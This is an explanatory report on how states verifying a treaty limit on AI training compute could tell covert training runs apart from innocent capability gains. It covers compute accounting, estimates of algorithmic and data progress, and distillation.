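# Innocent explanations for sudden AI capability gains under a limit on training compute

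## Compute limits and how capability is used to infer training compute

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computation used to train an AI model, or on the chips that could supply that computation. Some researchers want states to adopt such a limit by treaty, to stop or slow the development of AI systems that could do catastrophic harm. One way the parties could check one another's compliance is to track how capable their models are, since models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. If a rival's model suddenly improves, the cause may be a covert run, which is a hidden training run that exceeds the limit. The cause may also be an innocent gain, which is an improvement that needed no training computation above the limit. Innocent gains can come from better algorithms, better data, or giving the finished model longer to work on each question.

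### Counting the computation

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. In the first and usually broadest phase, pre-training, the model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

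A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on numbers, used to produce it, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has covered and a chip's performance to the car's speed. A few chips running for a year can perform the same number of operations as many chips running for a week.

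For most language models a short formula comes close enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is a rough count of the operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the parameter should change. N includes only active parameters because some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the unused ones require no computation.

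The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help companies determine whether parts of the EU's AI Act apply to them, include a worked example in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Anyone with the data centre's records can also calculate C by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The European Commission accepts this method too. A model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. An outsider studying a rival's model often has neither these records nor the figures needed for the other method.

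### The treaty proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers planning runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report them in advance, open their code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would separately ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. This ban is aimed at existing models, many of which cannot be recalled because their developers have published the parameters.

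No such treaty is in force, and the draft acknowledges that the political will for one does not exist. Laws have used compute thresholds only to trigger scrutiny. The EU's AI Act contains one, and a 2023 US executive order required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by the field's standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the authors place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The authors chose the lower figure partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

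The drafters would prefer to cap capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a ban after training comes too late. They cap compute instead because a developer can estimate it in advance. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is indispensable for training, that it is an objective quantity, and that outsiders can verify it afterwards. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a large training run as a fairly visible industrial event. It needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the developer has finished the model.

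All of these reasons rely on compute as a proxy for capability, which works only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same level of capability.

### One observation, two unknowns

Suppose the treaty is in force and a state cannot observe the training of a rival's model. The state can still estimate the compute used by testing the model and comparing its scores with those of earlier models whose training compute it knows or can estimate. The earlier models form a curve on which scores rise with compute, and the state reads off the compute that corresponds to the rival's score.

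The number that comes out is correct only if the rival trained its model about as efficiently as the developers of the earlier ones trained theirs. Efficiency does not stand still. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. To keep track of it, researchers use a quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, defines in its newsletter as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency:

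E = A × C

As before, C is the training compute. A is the software's efficiency relative to a reference date, so A = 1 for the methods of that date, and A = 4 for methods that reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute.

The observer reads E off the curve. Suppose E is 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the draft treaty's limit is 10^24. If the rival used the reference methods, its actual training compute, C, is also 3 × 10^24, three times the limit. If its methods are three times as efficient, C is exactly 10^24, which is just legal. If they are six times as efficient, C is 5 × 10^23, half the limit. The test scores are the same in all three cases. Measuring the capability more carefully only makes E more precise. It cannot determine C, because the observer has one equation with two unknowns, C and the efficiency of the rival's methods.

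GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same, yet Epoch AI found that it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. An observer who relied on the 2020 curve relating capability to training compute would have wrongly inferred that gpt-oss-20b took much more compute than GPT-3.

An observer could use the usual pace of software progress to estimate A separately, but that pace is fast (a severalfold gain each year, on Epoch AI's reading) and estimates of it are very uncertain. It is also an average over the field, and the observer needs the value for one laboratory. Some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and a state knows its own A far better than its rival's. A can also vary between runs at the same laboratory, because some innovations save proportionally more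 compute in large runs than in small ones.

A score can also rise for reasons that E does not cover, because E covers only what happened in training. Researchers measure such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same benefit. Suppose a scaffold, meaning software around a model that supplies tools or repeated attempts, raises the model's score on a programming test from 40% to 55%. If models without the scaffold need five times the training compute to improve that much, the scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on that test. It might have no effect on a test of historical facts. An observer who infers E from the programming score without knowing about the scaffold will overestimate E by a factor of five, even before dividing it into A and C.

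### Limits in FLOP, in chips and in chip-hours

The limit discussed so far is a number of FLOP. Negotiators could instead cap the number of chips a party may own or run together, or cap chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Inspectors could count chips more easily than operations, but the choice of unit changes which capability gains are innocent.

A developer that trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they reach 35% of the peak, the run comes to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's ceiling. If engineers then reduce the waiting and reach 50%, the same chips do about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the same month and produce a better model. That gain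 is innocent if the limit is set in chips or chip-hours, because it comes only from good engineering, but the run breaches the limit if it is set in FLOP. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, could also push the run over the ceiling.

The developer could also keep efficiency the same and extend the original run to a year. The run would then use about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times the FLOP ceiling, and twelve times the original chip-hours. A cap on chips alone would permit this because it requires no extra chips.

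Conversely, if the developer buys another 1,000 chips so that its finished model can work longer on each question, it uses no training compute, so a FLOP limit on training allows this but a cap on chips forbids it. A better training algorithm is innocent under all of these limits.

The MIRI draft caps training compute in FLOP and requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The chip rule makes the FLOP rule enforceable because clusters small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities are too slow to matter much, at least with the algorithms of 2025.

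### What counts as training

Even after settling on a unit, the parties would have to agree on which computation to count. Pistillo and colleagues found no accepted standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier trials and post-training. This mattered little when post-training used little compute, but it matters more now that developers of leading models rely on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

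The European Commission has a broader general rule, which is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text that developers generate with a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers need not count failed experiments in generating data or exploratory research that only taught staff something. They may also leave out the compute that went into a stronger model whose outputs they used for training, and the compute for training a reward model (a separate model that grades answers during reinforcement learning).

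Developers have to choose whether to count the compute used to run a grader. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the Commission's hardware method. For each stage of reinforcement learning, it counts a separate block of 32 chips used only to score the model's answers, which a less scrupulous developer might have left out.

Such choices can determine whether a developer has breached the limit. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP generating private training data and 9 × 10^23 FLOP training on it. The Commission's method counts both, for a total of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and generating data beforehand does not obviously fit that definition. On a narrow reading, only the 9 × 10^23 FLOP counts and the run is legal.

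The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. This seems reasonable for a law that triggers paperwork, but under a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, a developer could declare 8 × 10^23 in good faith and actually be over the limit.

### A hidden cluster and a better algorithm

Daley distinguishes hidden chips from gains in efficiency, although the two can look identical from outside. A hidden cluster of chips is forbidden, and the problem is detecting it. A gain in efficiency lets the same amount of compute produce more capability, so a compliant run may reach the outcome that the parties wanted the limit to prevent. He adds that reasoning models can gain new capabilities from more computation when they are used, without a new training run.

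A hidden cluster and a better algorithm require very different remedies. If the rival has a hidden cluster, the other parties need better intelligence, inspections and chip records, though the state may not grant the access these require. If the rival has found a better algorithm, inspectors could search every data centre in the country and find only legal training runs. The parties would then have to lower the ceiling or monitor something else. Algorithmic progress can quickly weaken a fixed ceiling. If algorithmic efficiency, A, trebled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after three years match the capability that required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

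MIRI's draft agreement provides for capability gains that come without more training compute. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the FLOP thresholds for thirty days, and keeping them lower after that would require the consent of the leading states. The agreement would also restrict research that makes training general-purpose AI dramatically cheaper, so a laboratory that made such a discovery could break the agreement while staying within the compute limit. This report calls an explanation "innocent" if the laboratory stayed within the compute limit, even if it broke another rule.

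The explanations for a sudden gain differ in which part of E = A × C they touch, and several touch neither part.

| Explanation | What changes | Place in E = A × C |
|---|---|---|
| Covert run | The developer uses more training compute than the limit allows | C rises above the limit |
| More efficient training algorithms | The same capability takes less compute | A rises |
| Better data | Each training token adds more capability | A rises |
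| Distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) | The new model draws on compute already spent on the stronger one | A appears to rise |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | Post-training improves work on multi-step problems | C rises within the limit, and A rises on such tasks |
| More compute per answer | The finished model works longer on each question | Neither |
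| Scaffold or better elicitation (effort to make a model show what it can already do) | Testers get more out of the same model | Neither |
| Change in the test | Questions, scoring or conditions differ | Neither; only the score moves |

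## Gains from more efficient training algorithms

A developer with a better training algorithm gets more capability from each FLOP. In E = A × C, efficiency A rises while training compute C stays the same. This can explain a rival's sudden capability gain only if the rival could have improved its efficiency enough in the time it had, without larger training runs. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from almost nothing to several hundredfold, and recent experiments suggest that much of the past gain appeared only because developers kept adding compute.

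### Less compute for the same loss

Researchers follow pre-training by the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For any one algorithm, the loss falls as training compute rises, roughly along a power law:

L = L₀ + B × C^(−α)

L₀ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because text is never fully predictable. B and α depend on the algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured α of about 0.093 for small models of the modern type. At that value, doubling the compute removes only about 6% of the loss above L₀. An algorithm that removes the same 6% with no extra compute therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

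Mixture-of-experts, the design used in DeepSeek-V3 and many other recent models, lowers the loss in this way. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose such a model has 40 billion parameters but each token passes through 10 billion. Only those 10 billion count toward N in C ≈ 6ND, so training takes as many FLOP per token as it would for a dense model with 10 billion parameters, but the mixture-of-experts model can learn more.

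Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier comparisons that mixture-of-experts models reduce the training compute needed by up to 2× relative to dense models. A mixture-of-experts run of 10^24 FLOP could then match the performance of a dense run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP without anyone breaking the limit.

An algorithm's efficiency gain may differ between scales. If a new algorithm lowers B and leaves α unchanged, it saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and researchers call it scale-independent. If it raises α, the curve becomes steeper and the saving grows with the size of the run, so the algorithm is scale-dependent.

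Mixture-of-experts may belong with the scale-dependent changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimates the gain at 7× for runs of 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates it at 20× for runs of 10^20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely. An observer who doesn't know whether a rival's design gains 2× or 20× is already uncertain about C by a factor of ten.

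### More FLOP from the same chips

Engineers can also speed up training without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, a program that reorganises one of the slowest steps in a language model, saves time and energy but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. Improving utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, has the same effect. Lower-precision arithmetic raises the peak speed. These methods let a developer do more operations per chip-hour, so they raise C, whereas a better algorithm raises A.

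The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example did about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days at 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, they would do about 2.6 × 10^24 in the same time. An observer who counted the chips exactly but assumed the old settings would underestimate C by nearly a factor of three.

Gains of this kind run out. A developer that starts at 35% utilisation can improve it by at most a factor of 2.9, and in practice by much less. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed on chips that support it, but rounding errors grow and eventually spoil the training. Better engineering is an innocent explanation only if the limit is measured in chips or chip-hours, in which case it can account for a one-off gain equivalent to a few times more compute.

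### Estimates of the yearly rate

Nobody outside a laboratory can observe A directly, so researchers estimate its growth from published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew roughly 3× a year, the rate the MIRI draft also assumes. The estimate covers only pre-training and predates reasoning models.

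More recent models are harder to compare with old ones because tests wear out. Within a year or two the best models score close to 100%, and the next test is so hard that older models score nothing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, on a single scale. Their method assigns a capability to each model and a difficulty to each test, and picks the values that best reproduce the scores. They then split capability into a part that comes from compute and a part that comes from software:

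capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains each time it multiplies its training compute by e (about 2.7) without changing the recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. The value of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's rise with an unchanged recipe would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times the compute, so the central estimate is 6× a year.

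That figure depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone implies 4× a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates across the three generations range from 1× to 50×. When Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from all the models together, they got 2.7× a year, while a plain regression on compute and release date gave 20×. The method also assumes that software progress does not depend on scale, which they did not have the data to test.

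Researchers can also estimate progress without the equation, by picking a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measuring how fast the compute fell. This measures the rate of catch-up progress, since somebody had already reached that capability with more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues got estimates from 2× to 400× a year this way, with a median of about 10×. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, got a median of 16×, according to a survey of such estimates by Epoch AI. His overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

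Comparing models from different developers can overstate the pace of software progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If a month of software progress explained that difference, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. More likely, the two laboratories were not equally efficient to begin with. A state that compares a rival's new model with a recent one of its own can make the same mistake.

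Anson Ho, who led both papers, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 that his best guess for software progress across all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He thinks better data account for much of it. He calls the evidence shoddy and says he might give a different number on another day.

One of his reasons for doubt comes from Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Statistical estimates like that of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treat all laboratories as equally efficient at any given date. Whitfill shows that this biases the estimates if laboratories with better algorithms also tend to use more or less training data than their peers. If they use less, the estimates will understate the value of data and credit algorithms with gains that came from scale. If they use more, the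 estimates will understate the gains from algorithms.

Using experiments that hold the algorithm fixed as a check, Whitfill makes a first-pass estimate that the published rate is about nine times too high. This factor of nine applies to the exponent, so if it held for the whole of a 3× yearly gain, the true gain would be 3^(1/9), or about 1.13× a year. Estimating k from a single family of models, as the Rosetta Stone paper does, reduces this bias but leaves very few models to work with.

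### Two changes behind most of the gain

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls both the algorithm and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate, which they attribute to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, of a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations behind it. They began with ablations, in which they changed one component of a model at a time and measured how much more compute the altered version needed to reach the same loss.

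The savings were small. On a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) saved 1.67. Changing where the network rescales its internal values gave the largest gain, 1.87. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, made less than 5% difference.

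A modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than the pre-2017 design it replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains together gives 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that a part reverted on its own no longer fits the parts around it, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributes. An analyst who multiplied the published gains of every technique in a rival's model would overestimate the total saving in the same way, in this case by nearly a factor of three.

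The experimenters then looked for changes whose benefit grows with scale. Before 2017, most good language models were LSTMs, networks that read text in order and carry forward a running memory. That year, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which lets each token draw directly on any earlier one. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With those exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9× at a fairly high loss and 29× at a lower one. The advantage was about 77× when extrapolated to 2017 compute levels.

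A Transformer with all post-2017 improvements removed had an α of 0.089, only slightly lower than the modern version's. Those improvements shifted the curve without making it much steeper.

The other scale-dependent change they identified concerns how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The mistake in the earlier recommendation did little harm in small runs but more in large ones. Developers can correct it without new hardware or extra FLOP.

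At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the study uses for 2023, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a gain of 352× and the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7×. The other changes in the study, including mixture-of-experts at 2×, together give only 2.6×, which brings the total to about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations they did not test may explain the difference.

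The large numbers come from a long extrapolation. The biggest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which implies a training run of roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 level is about 65,000 times higher. If the gap between the two exponents is wrong by a quarter in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even if the fitted curve still passes through the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP. Varying the gap in a different way gives a range from 17× to over 2 million×. Hardly anyone has studied how to scale up LSTMs, and a better-tuned one might narrow the difference.

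The qualitative finding is more robust, because the Transformer's advantage already grows within the measured range and the two changes still account for most of the gain under all of these variations.

### Progress with compute held fixed

If most past efficiency gains grew with scale, a developer that cannot increase its compute should expect smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may amount to only a 20× gain in efficiency, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

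Forethought makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of their study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× for developers who increased their compute along the historical path, but only 155× for one who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. In the second case, efficiency doubled about every 13 months rather than every 7, and nearly all the progress came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which a developer can do only once.

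An experiment on newer methods also found a slow rate. *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) combined a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Changes to the model and training method improved efficiency by 1.24× a year, or 1.57× with better data included. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small for some improvements to show. They also think that model research mainly helped by stopping large runs from breaking down, which an experiment on small runs does not measure.

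*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on AI systems doing AI research, illustrates the idea with a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals C × min(A, C). Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches C, so if C stays fixed, capability cannot exceed C².

Epoch AI points out, however, that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is also far from the scale of these experiments. A compliant developer training at that ceiling already has the Transformer's full advantage for a run of that size. To train more efficiently, it needs either a new method or one that others already use but it does not.

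A laboratory's models can improve abruptly when it adopts methods that others already use. For example, a laboratory that still trained dense models could switch to mixture-of-experts. One that still divided its compute between model size and training data in Kaplan's way would gain about 18× in efficiency at 10^24 FLOP by switching to the Chinchilla split, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula. But the Chinchilla result has been public since 2022, so few serious developers can still have that gain available.

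A new method's advantage over older ones could also grow with compute. Suppose a laboratory finds a successor to the Transformer that is only as efficient as the Transformer at 10^20 FLOP, but whose advantage grows as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. It would be 6 times as efficient as the Transformer at 10^22 FLOP and about 36 times as efficient at 10^24. The laboratory's small experiments would have looked unremarkable, even to a rival that read every paper on them. Its first full-sized model, trained legally with 10^24 FLOP, would then perform like a Transformer trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

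The laboratory would have trouble proving this with little compute. A demonstration at 10^20 FLOP would show no gain from the new method, so the laboratory would have to train models at several scales and let the inspectors fit the slope themselves. Even then, the inspectors would have to extrapolate.

Forethought concludes that a cap would probably hold capabilities down for longer than the draft's figure of 3× a year implies, which weakens the draft's case for restricting research. Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress than the historical record suggests. Each increase in scale makes new methods worthwhile, and nobody knows how many more would become worthwhile at scales that researchers have barely explored. This second argument is weaker at 10^24 FLOP, because leading developers passed that scale years ago.

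### When a legal run matches an older, larger one

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP before the treaty capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP. If the best training methods were equally efficient when the cap began, the largest legal run would have had a tenth of the compute needed to match that model. If software progress then multiplies training efficiency by r each year, a legal run can match the earlier model after 12 / log₁₀(r) months.

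| Yearly rate | Basis for the rate | Months to match the older model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Model and training changes in small runs (Dwarkesh Podcast) | about 130 |
| 1.57× | The same with better data (Dwarkesh Podcast) | 61 |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 25 |
| 6× | Central estimate of the Rosetta Stone paper (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 15 |
| 10× | Best guess for all training (Epoch AI) | 12 |
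| 60× | A high rate within Scher's interval | 7 |

Suppose a rival's model matches the older one after exactly 12 months. An observer who assumes that training efficiency improves 3× a year divides 10^25 by 3 and infers a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit. At 10× a year, the inferred run is exactly at the limit, and at 60× it would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of the limit. Whether the observer infers a violation depends entirely on the assumed rate, and informed researchers' estimates of that rate differ by more than the range used here.

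The uncertainty also compounds. If the rate holds steady, an interval of 2× to 50× after one year becomes 4× to 2,500× after two. The longer a treaty has been in force, the less an observer can learn about a rival's compute by comparing its models with pre-treaty ones. Recent legal models are a better reference if the observer knows how they were trained.

### Automated research

Every rate in the table comes from a period in which people did most of the research. If AI systems took it over, efficiency might rise much faster. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which its author calls speculative, gives a median guess of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after full automation for a company going as fast as it can, or about five years of progress at the present pace. If a developer could achieve this gain without larger training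 runs, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that had previously required 10^30 FLOP, and an observer relying on any rate in the table would conclude that the developer had cheated.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a loop would sustain itself. In the usual models, the answer depends on a parameter for the returns to research, also written r. Doubling total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and if r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Epoch AI finds published estimates on both sides of 1. Many of them assume software progress of 3× a year, and replacing this with 10× would raise r severalfold. But the estimates also count gains from growing compute as gains from research, and correcting that would lower r. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent an explosion, but he still gives about a 15% chance to five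 orders of magnitude of progress in a year.

The shortage would affect experiments as well as the final run. A researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale, so even an automated researcher would need large runs to find out which ones hold up. A treaty would make those runs scarce, and the MIRI draft's separate restrictions on research could also rule out smaller experiments.

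Patel and Han's results offer some evidence on the other side, since most of the gains in their experiment came from choosing and filtering training text. In a comment reported by Dwarkesh Podcast, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that automated researchers could find many improvements of that kind simply by training on different data and testing the result. Such tests can use small models, as Patel and Han's did, but a filter that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until filtering nothing worked best.

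## Gains from better data and from copying stronger models

Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP whether the token comes from a chemistry textbook or a page of spam. A developer that replaces the spam with textbook pages uses the same training compute and gets a more capable model, so an observer sees efficiency, A, rise. Developers can also train on text that a stronger model wrote. They then benefit from the compute already used to train that model, and a lagging laboratory can improve very suddenly.

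### Better data for the same FLOP

A raw scrape of the web is full of duplicates, advertising and garbled pages. Learning to predict these does little to improve a model's test scores, so developers filter them out. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. UltraFineWeb (2025) draws on far larger scrapes and uses a classifier trained to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. In the experiment that Patel and Han ran for Dwarkesh Podcast, switching from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while six years of changes to the model and training method cut it by a factor of 3.7.

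Filtering may help less at 10^24 FLOP than in these small runs, because a large model can learn nearly everything in its training data, while in a small one every poor page displaces something useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a big compute budget would have to train on the same text dozens of times. Most of the experiment's datasets were selected from one web archive, Common Crawl, so the gains from filtering are finite.

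A developer can also change the data mix, meaning the proportions of code, scientific papers, forum posts and so on. In Patel and Han's tests, training on The Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical papers, patents and court opinions, gave worse results than training on OpenWebText. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, where patents and code are little help. The Pile might well have done better on a programming test. A better mix gets more from each FLOP because it uses less compute on skills the developer doesn't need, and the model may get worse at those.

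With synthetic data, the developer decides what the text contains. People who post a solution online often skip the steps they find obvious. A model can write out every step, in thousands of variations, for the kind of problem that the developer's own model is weak at. The developer's model then learns more of the skill it lacks from each token than it would from a token of web text.

Developers also buy data. They pay doctors, programmers and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and pay for training environments, such as a replica of a shopping website in which a model practises tasks while a program checks the result. More of the training FLOP then goes to practising the work that customers want done, and an hour of a doctor's time adds nothing to C. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, according to Epoch AI. Evidence of this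 kind of gain would be in invoices and contracts, which chip records don't cover.

### How much of software progress is data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. His main example compares Qwen3, a model family that Alibaba released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He says the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 is vastly better because Alibaba trained it on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. He accepts that there have been a few real algorithmic advances, chiefly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but thinks that even this depended on good data.

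The comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, since Qwen3 was also trained on more data, and Millidge says he presents no detailed evidence. He suggested testing his view by training old and new recipes on old and new data with equal compute. Patel and Han ran an experiment much like this, and the result supports his view, at least for small models.

Anson Ho, in his newsletter for Epoch AI, accepts the argument only in part. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and Ho doubts that architectural changes could explain a gain that large. He finds synthetic data and distillation the most convincing part of Millidge's case. But some of the studies that measured very fast progress tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and they still found high rates. When Ho and his coauthors tried to split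 past progress into its sources, most of it seemed to come from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result. He also attributes a good part of the progress to scale-dependent methods such as the Transformer.

Different causes produce different patterns of gains across tests, which can help an observer tell them apart. A better architecture should help on nearly every test, while targeted data helps most on the skills the developer targeted. If a rival's scores rise steeply on popular benchmarks but barely change on unfamiliar questions, better data is a more likely explanation than a hidden computing cluster.

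### How distillation works

Distillation of a language model usually takes four steps, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by checking the final number or running the code.
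4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it would with any other text.

None of this requires the teacher's parameters or code. A developer that has the parameters can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher outputs.

Distillation takes little compute because the student model trains on solutions that the teacher model has already found. A model that learns to solve hard problems by trial and error may fail dozens of times for each success, and every attempt uses compute.

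DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, was trained to copy Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Dividing 100 by 3 suggests a compute-equivalent gain of about 33. The true figure is lower, because an ordinary model would also need less than BERT's full compute to reach 97% of its performance.

In January 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving reasoning in the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. It scored 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, R1.

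That same year, a Stanford-led team fine-tuned a similar Qwen model on only 1,000 examples with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model, s1, scored 50% on the competition, up from 27% before fine-tuning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, developers have to report a run only if it uses at least 10^22 FLOP. The scores are rough because the competition has 30 questions, so each one is worth over three points. Both teams started from a capable model that had already been trained with far more compute.

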